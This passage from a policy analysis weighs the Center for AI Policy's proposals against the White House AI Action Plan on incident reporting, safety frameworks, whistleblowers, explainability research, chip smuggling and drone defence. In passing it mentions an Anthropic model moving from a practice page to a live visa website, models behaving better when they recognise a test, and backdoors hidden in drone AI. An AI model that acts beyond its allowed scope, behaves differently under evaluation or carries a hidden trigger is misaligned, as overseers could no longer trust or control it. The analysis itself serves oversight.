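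CISA's standing is a further difficulty, because CAIP's scheme depended on CISA to receive the reports and act on them. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that the administration had left CISA out of public discussions of the new task force, and that experts thought the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it.

### Emergency planning

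CAIP also wanted the administration to "insist" that frontier developers take part in emergency planning, which it described in its press release as a set of requirements. The model in its March list was the tabletop exercise, in which officials and companies talk through what they would do in an invented crisis.

CISA held the first federal exercise on AI incidents in 2024. It lasted four hours and simulated a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. Participants worked out what information they could share and how companies and the government would deal with each other. OpenAI praised the initiative. CAIP wanted the government to expand it, require frontier companies to attend, and rehearse autonomous cyberattacks, biological threats and drone attacks on infrastructure.

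There is a case for making attendance compulsory even though companies already come willingly, because a crisis could begin at the one company that stayed away, and attending is a small burden compared with an audit. A bigger weakness in CAIP's proposal is that a company could comply by sending a lawyer who says nothing. A realistic exercise requires developers to discuss how their own defences might fail, and they will probably do that only if they trust the officials present.

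CAIP ran a tabletop exercise with Fairfax County, Virginia, on 30 January 2025. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) describes scenarios in which AI tools undermined trust in first responders or disrupted their work, causing anything from delays to long shutdowns. Participants from public safety agencies, federal agencies and national associations considered threats that experts expected within six to twelve months. Green-Lowe said afterwards that the threat was "outpacing our preparedness". CAIP did not name any AI developer among the participants, so the exercise supports the case for training emergency services better than the case for imposing requirements on developers.

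The plan accepts that "prudent planning is required" in case AI systems fail, but it assigns the work to federal agencies:

- NIST would work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to bring AI into the standards and equipment of incident response teams.
- CISA's response playbooks, which federal agencies follow after a cyberattack, would cover AI systems. Agencies' security chiefs would have to consult their chief AI officers.
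- Security and intelligence agencies would encourage the responsible sharing of AI vulnerabilities.

The administration also considered emergency arrangements with industry, though for the military's needs. AGORA's copy of the plan shows that it wanted agreements with cloud companies to give the Defense Department priority access to computing power in a national emergency.

Ten months after the AI Action Plan, NIST held a workshop to work out what counts as an AI incident and whether existing guidance was adequate. Raunak and Cihon announced two projects there, one to update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI and one to recommend responses to misuse and malfunction. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) discussed changes to NIST's main incident response guide, last revised in 2025.

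The October practices are more concrete. Hoefer writes that they call on developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what an agent did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system. A developer that followed them would be much better prepared than under the plan alone. However, they remain voluntary, and good record-keeping does not replace rehearsing a crisis with the people who would have to manage it.

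In November CISA also issued a more detailed form for reporting cyber incidents. Mascellino writes that its categories include malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats. An AI agent acting without instructions could use the first three, but the categories give little information about why it did so.

### Stolen weights at Halden

Suppose Halden, the hypothetical developer whose model is extremely good at finding flaws in software, discovers that someone has copied the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without Halden's safeguards.

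Under CAIP's scheme, with the CIRCIA rule in force and Halden covered, the company would have to tell CISA by Thursday morning. It could send what little it knew and add details later. CISA could warn other developers to look for the same intruder and urge water utilities to repair their systems quickly. Halden's staff would already have met the officials in an exercise, so they would know whom to call and the officials would have some idea of what the model could do. This would give the defenders a few days' head start, but nobody could get the weights back, and CAIP proposes no emergency powers for that in its summary.

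Under the plan, Halden could warn the AI-ISAC or CAISI, or tell no one. It might want the government's help in catching the thief, but it would also consider customers, investors and lawsuits. If it kept quiet, the first sign of the theft could be a series of attacks on utilities. The updated playbooks would then help federal agencies protect their own systems.

State law might not fill this gap. California counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so Halden might have no duty to report a theft until someone was hurt. The law therefore gives poor early warning of theft, the kind of incident CAIP's proposal handles best.

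### Published safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's account of how it tests for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. In the March list, CAIP wanted the law to require every developer of significant AI to publish one. Most leading companies had already published one, but the frameworks varied in detail and some companies had broken promises to publish. CAIP wanted each framework to describe the developer's general approach, its governance and who was responsible for what, without revealing trade secrets or security information.

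The safety plans in CAIP's January document would have gone to the government instead of being published, and ideally outside parties would have checked that developers followed them. Publication lets employees, journalists and customers notice a broken promise, while a confidential plan can include details that would help an attacker. Both approaches share a weakness, because the company writes its own framework and can promise very little. CAIP's proposed audits would address this by testing the model regardless of the framework's contents.

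The White House plan proposed no such requirement, and the states acted first. California's SB 53 has required published frameworks since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines in New York reach $1 million for a first violation, a small sum for a company of that size, though the bad publicity might cost it more. Illinois has a similar law that also requires the annual audit.

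SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary federal accord in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports the deadlines they accepted in December. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

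This is closer to what CAIP wanted than anything in the plan, and it comes from the same administration. But the companies can withdraw, the auditors have no deadline, and only one of the five commitments, the timetable, involves an announcement. Readers of a published framework can at least compare it with what the company later does.

### Whistleblower protection

All the reports described so far depend on the company noticing a problem and deciding to mention it. If it doesn't, an employee can tell the authorities. In January 2025, CAIP pointed out that federal law had dedicated protections for people who report problems in meat safety, aviation and securities, but none for employees of AI companies. It asked Congress to protect these employees if they reported that a company had broken the law, failed to keep its public safety commitments or created a model that risked causing critical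 harm.

The second and third grounds matter most, because a developer can do something very dangerous with AI without breaking any law, but they are also the hardest to define. Employees often disagree about risk, and a company may fear that a resentful employee will use the law to justify leaking secrets. In *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), a forerunner of the January document, the Center for AI Policy had tried to address this concern by combining respect for trade secrets with possible payments to whistleblowers.

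The White House plan contains no protections for AI whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a problem would have less protection than CAIP wanted.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, as CAIP was closing. The bill would forbid retaliation against workers who report violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger to the public. These categories cover CAIP's first ground and much of its third. Workers who report a broken safety promise would be protected only if it also fell into one of these categories. The bill does not appear to have become law and, like the FRONTIER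 Act, will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The subject became more pressing in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had breached its trust over sensitive information. The researchers disputed that account and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety.

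### The plan's pressure on the states

The administration saw such state rules as a possible obstacle. The plan directed agencies that fund AI programmes to consider each state's "regulatory climate" and to limit funding where a state's rules might make the funding less effective. It also called for the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work. In December 2025, Trump went further and signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

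The administration argues that AI is at an early stage and too important to "smother in bureaucracy". On this view, federal money achieves less in a state whose rules prevent companies from using the technology. The December order added that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. The plan allowed for "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, but gave no example.

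These arguments are stronger against broad state laws than against the ones in this section. New York's rules would not cover start-ups, which do not have $500 million in revenue. California, New York and Illinois define an incident in nearly the same way, although a developer will have 15 days to report most incidents in one state and 72 hours in the other two. A single federal standard would be simpler, but the plan did not propose one for safety reports. Cutting a state's funding because of such a law would therefore have put pressure on the only American governments that were requiring these reports.

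## Explainability research, chip export enforcement and drone defence

In its remaining three requests, CAIP asked the government to spend money and hire people, without putting any new duty on AI developers. An administration opposed to regulation could accept such requests more easily, but the administration was also trying to shrink many agencies, including the one that CAIP wanted to do the explainability research.

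### Why engineers often cannot explain an output

Engineers can usually trace a wrong answer from ordinary software to a line of code, but a language model has no such line. Training adjusts billions of weights until the model predicts well, and nobody decides what any single weight is for. The model also tends to spread each concept over many internal units, which each take part in many other concepts. An engineer can therefore read every number in a model and still not know why it recommended one drug over another. The model's own explanation is unreliable because it is another output, and may have little to do with the calculation that produced the recommendation.

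Explainability researchers look inside a model for the causes of its behavior. Suppose they find an internal pattern that appears whenever a model refuses to help with a bioweapon. The pattern might cause the refusal, or it might only mark the topic as biology. If they suppress the pattern and the model starts to help, they have much better evidence that it causes the refusal. An auditor could then check whether the pattern still appears when a user disguises the request.

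CAIP wanted the National Science Foundation (NSF) to speed up its research on such questions. It wrote in its March list that researchers had too little computing power to pursue promising lines of work. A university can study a small model cheaply, but the results may not hold for a frontier model. CAIP therefore proposed investing in the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and giving academics more computing power for explainability research. NSF had launched a NAIRR pilot in 2024 to expand access to data and computing, according to a House Science Committee hearing document (2026). In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the plan, Vivek Chilukuri warned that without wider access a few large companies could become gatekeepers.

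### AI Forge

The plan identifies the same problem as CAIP. According to AGORA's copy, it acknowledges that technologists often "cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, with CAISI and NSF. The programme would cover interpretability, control (keeping AI systems within the limits their operators set) and robustness to deliberate attacks. The plan also supports a permanent operation to follow the NAIRR pilot, but it reserves no computing power for explainability.

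DARPA and NSF created the programme under the name AI Forge. In January 2026 they brought together eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the resulting guide for universities, cites the plan's recommendation as the programme's origin. One research challenge in the guide is to find the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of steps. Investigators would face that problem in explaining why the Anthropic model moved from a broken practice page to a live visa website.

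AI Forge also addresses CAIP's complaint about computing power, at least for the teams it selects. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme, told a conference in August that the companies would supply computing power and credits for using their models. His slides (Marge 2026, in *Frontier AI for National Security*) show DARPA as lead and NSF as co-lead.

In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, Marge described university projects costing $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. The first round capped budgets at $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. In August 2026, the page listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. By October, the organisers had set the challenges for a second round and added a fourth research area, AI assurance. GovSignals' *Accelerating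 AI breakthroughs for national security*, which lists those challenges, does not mention any awards from the first round. It is unclear whether any of the programme's research has begun.

AI Forge is also narrower than CAIP's request, because it focuses on problems that matter to the military and the intelligence agencies. DARPA argues that private industry neglects these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. The resulting methods might not work for a hospital that wants to understand a diagnostic model, but the hospital could try them, because the programme expects teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences.

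The administration gave CAIP a programme close to what it wanted, but also tried to cut the budget of NSF, the agency that CAIP had asked to do the work. It proposed reducing NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion for the 2026 fiscal year. Congress refused and approved about $8.75 billion in January 2026. Meanwhile, NSF announced $100 million for five AI research institutes and a hub to coordinate them, and $75 million for an open AI infrastructure project to which the chipmaker Nvidia added $77 million. But this money supports many kinds of research, including materials science and education, and only a small part of it is likely to help explain how models work.

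### Will the research be ready in time?

Explainability research may not produce anything an auditor can rely on before dangerous models arrive. DARPA's own guide acknowledges that interpretability methods do not yet scale and that many current ones find only correlations. Automating the explanations could make things worse if people trusted a fluent but false account. A project also lasts up to a year, while companies release new models much more often, so most customers may have stopped using a model by the time a team understands it.

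CAIP could reply that partial understanding is still useful. An auditor who cannot explain a whole model might still detect that it has recognised a test and is behaving unusually well. Some methods will probably carry over from one model to the next, even if particular findings don't. The research also costs little compared with training a frontier model.

These are good reasons to fund the work, but not to wait for it before requiring audits, which CAIP ranked first. The control research in AI Forge is also a useful hedge. One challenge, for example, is to build secure "sandboxes" that restrict what an agent can do, on the assumption that nobody can be sure of its goals. These sandboxes could work even if nobody ever managed to explain the agent's behavior.

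### How controlled chips reach China

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but companies in many other countries can buy them. Smugglers exploit the difference roughly as follows:

1. A Chinese buyer arranges for a company in a third country to order servers that contain the chips.
2. The company tells the seller that it will use them in a local data centre.
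3. When the servers arrive, the company sends them on, perhaps through another intermediary and with false customs papers.
4. The servers reach China, and the company may close before anyone asks where they went.

Peter Wildeford of IAPS cited a Financial Times report that smugglers had taken more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China while the administration was writing the plan. The shipments included some of Nvidia's newest products.

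BIS field staff on such cases are either special agents, who investigate suspected smugglers and gather evidence for prosecutors, or export control officers, who work abroad and check on buyers. Before a sale, an officer can visit the supposed data centre to see whether it has enough electricity for the servers, and after delivery can count the servers and compare their serial numbers with the seller's records. A single visit proves little, because a company could pass the inspection and ship the servers elsewhere the following week. Repeated or unannounced visits are harder to cheat but require more officers.

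In the summary of its submission, CAIP asks for more field agents but does not name a sum. In its March list, CAIP proposed an additional $75 million a year for BIS to hire enough staff, and a one-time $100 million to fix the bureau's computer systems. BIS had a budget of about $191 million at the time, so the annual increase would have been about 40%. The computer systems matter because officers need good data on shipments and company ownership to know which warehouses to visit. Emily Kilcrease of CNAS called the "creakiness" of such government systems a well-known problem that no administration had solved.

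### Location checks

The plan first recommends exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips and working with intelligence officials to find out where smugglers are diverting them. It also proposes more monitoring in high-risk countries, especially those without a BIS export control officer. It does not call for any hiring, although sending officers to those countries would be an obvious way to increase monitoring.

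A location check can use the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key that no other device has. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, and the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. A slow reply proves much less, since the network might be busy.

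Such checks could cover thousands of chips that officers would never have time to visit. However, a smuggler can disconnect a chip, and BIS would then know only that it had stopped replying, so someone would still have to go and look. Onni Aarne of IAPS, who co-wrote an early report on location verification, said when the plan came out that BIS would need more money to act on the information. The checks also miss a simpler route, in which a Chinese company rents chips over the internet while they stay in the third country.

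The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill from May 2025, would go further than the plan by requiring location verification on controlled chips. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted their products or tampered with the mechanism. As with the FRONTIER Act, Congress has until January 2027 to pass it. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed optional software to estimate a chip's location. This would help honest data centre operators track their equipment, but smugglers would have no reason to install it.

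BIS's funding rose through the ordinary budget, not because of the plan. The administration asked for about $303 million for 2026, and Congress approved about $235 million, an increase of about $44 million. That increase is well over half of CAIP's annual figure, but it has to cover all of BIS's work, including controls on many goods besides AI chips, and new agents need time to learn the job.

### What is left to enforce

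The administration repeatedly changed its policy on which chips China could buy. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules, and in July reversed the decision. That December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. BIS issued a new export policy for the H200 in January 2026, and Beijing decided to block imports of the chip, according to a podcast summary on PlayPodcasts.

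Supporters of these sales argue that Chinese companies will stay dependent on American technology if they can buy it. Aarne thought the sales would mainly help Chinese AI companies win customers around the world and would do little to slow Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. He noted that the plan did not make clear which chips the United States would sell to China, and he suspected disagreement within the administration.

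Legal sales reduce the need for smuggling, but they do not make field agents unnecessary. Nvidia's best chips remained off limits when the H200 policy came out, so smugglers still had valuable chips to carry. The H200 licences also came with conditions on security and use, which somebody has to check. But the policy also weakens the case for enforcement, because CAIP wanted to keep advanced AI away from "bad actors", and an extra officer in Malaysia does less to achieve that if a Chinese company can get a powerful chip with a licence.

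### Why an AI group asked for drone defence

The request for drone defence takes up only one line in the summary of CAIP's submission. It is relevant to AI policy because AI lets a drone navigate and recognise objects with less help from a pilot. Police can often stop an ordinary drone by jamming its radio signal, but this does not work on a drone that no longer needs the signal. AI could also let one attacker control many drones at once.

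CAIP had explained another danger a week earlier, in response to a BIS inquiry into foreign technology in drones. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Securing the ICTS Supply Chain* (2025) warned that an adversary could corrupt the data used to train a drone's software or hide a backdoor that allowed remote control. A farmer's drone might work normally for years and then respond to a hidden command. CAIP recommended three requirements:

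- manufacturers would verify the origin of training data, keep records of AI models from other companies and authenticate software updates;
- operators would be able to override or switch off the AI quickly if a drone behaved erratically;
- drones would have to pass stress tests against hostile tactics, false GPS signals and corrupted sensor data.

The override is the simplest of these measures and would also help with accidents, though a well-made backdoor might disable it. Stress tests could also miss a backdoor, because testers would not know what triggers it. Better explainability research might eventually help testers look for backdoors inside the software. None of these measures would stop an attacker who builds or modifies a drone, so the comment covers only part of what CAIP later asked the White House to do.

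The plan treats drones as products that America should manufacture. Under the plan, the Commerce Department would bring companies and officials together to identify supply chain problems for American drone and robot makers. More domestic production could reduce the risk of foreign backdoors, but it would not protect crowds from attacks with American-made drones.

### Drone defence outside the plan

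The administration may have left civilian drone defence out of the plan because it was already addressing the issue elsewhere. On 6 June 2025, nearly seven weeks before the plan, Trump signed an executive order on "airspace sovereignty". It set up a federal task force, told aviation regulators to propose limits on drone flights over sensitive sites, and promoted better detection and more help for local police. In July, Congress provided $500 million for state and local governments to defend against drones. The first half went mainly to the states hosting the 2026 World Cup.

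The annual defence act of December 2025 made a bigger legal change by allowing state and local officers to disable threatening drones once they have the necessary federal training. Previously, only a few federal agencies could lawfully jam or bring down such drones, so police at a stadium could do little except look for the pilot. This change is probably the closest the government came to granting CAIP's request, although the World Cup and a series of drone sightings over New Jersey in late 2024 explain it better than the single line in CAIP's submission.

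The government also acted on foreign drones, but more bluntly than CAIP had suggested. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones for sale in the United States. The Commerce Department withdrew its planned restrictions on Chinese drones the following month. A ban on new foreign models is easier to enforce than checks on training data, but it allows existing ones to keep flying and involves no testing of the AI in American drones.

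Most of these measures would work best against a drone that a pilot controls by radio. Against an autonomous drone, police may need nets, interceptors or other physical means, which are expensive and can be dangerous above a crowd.
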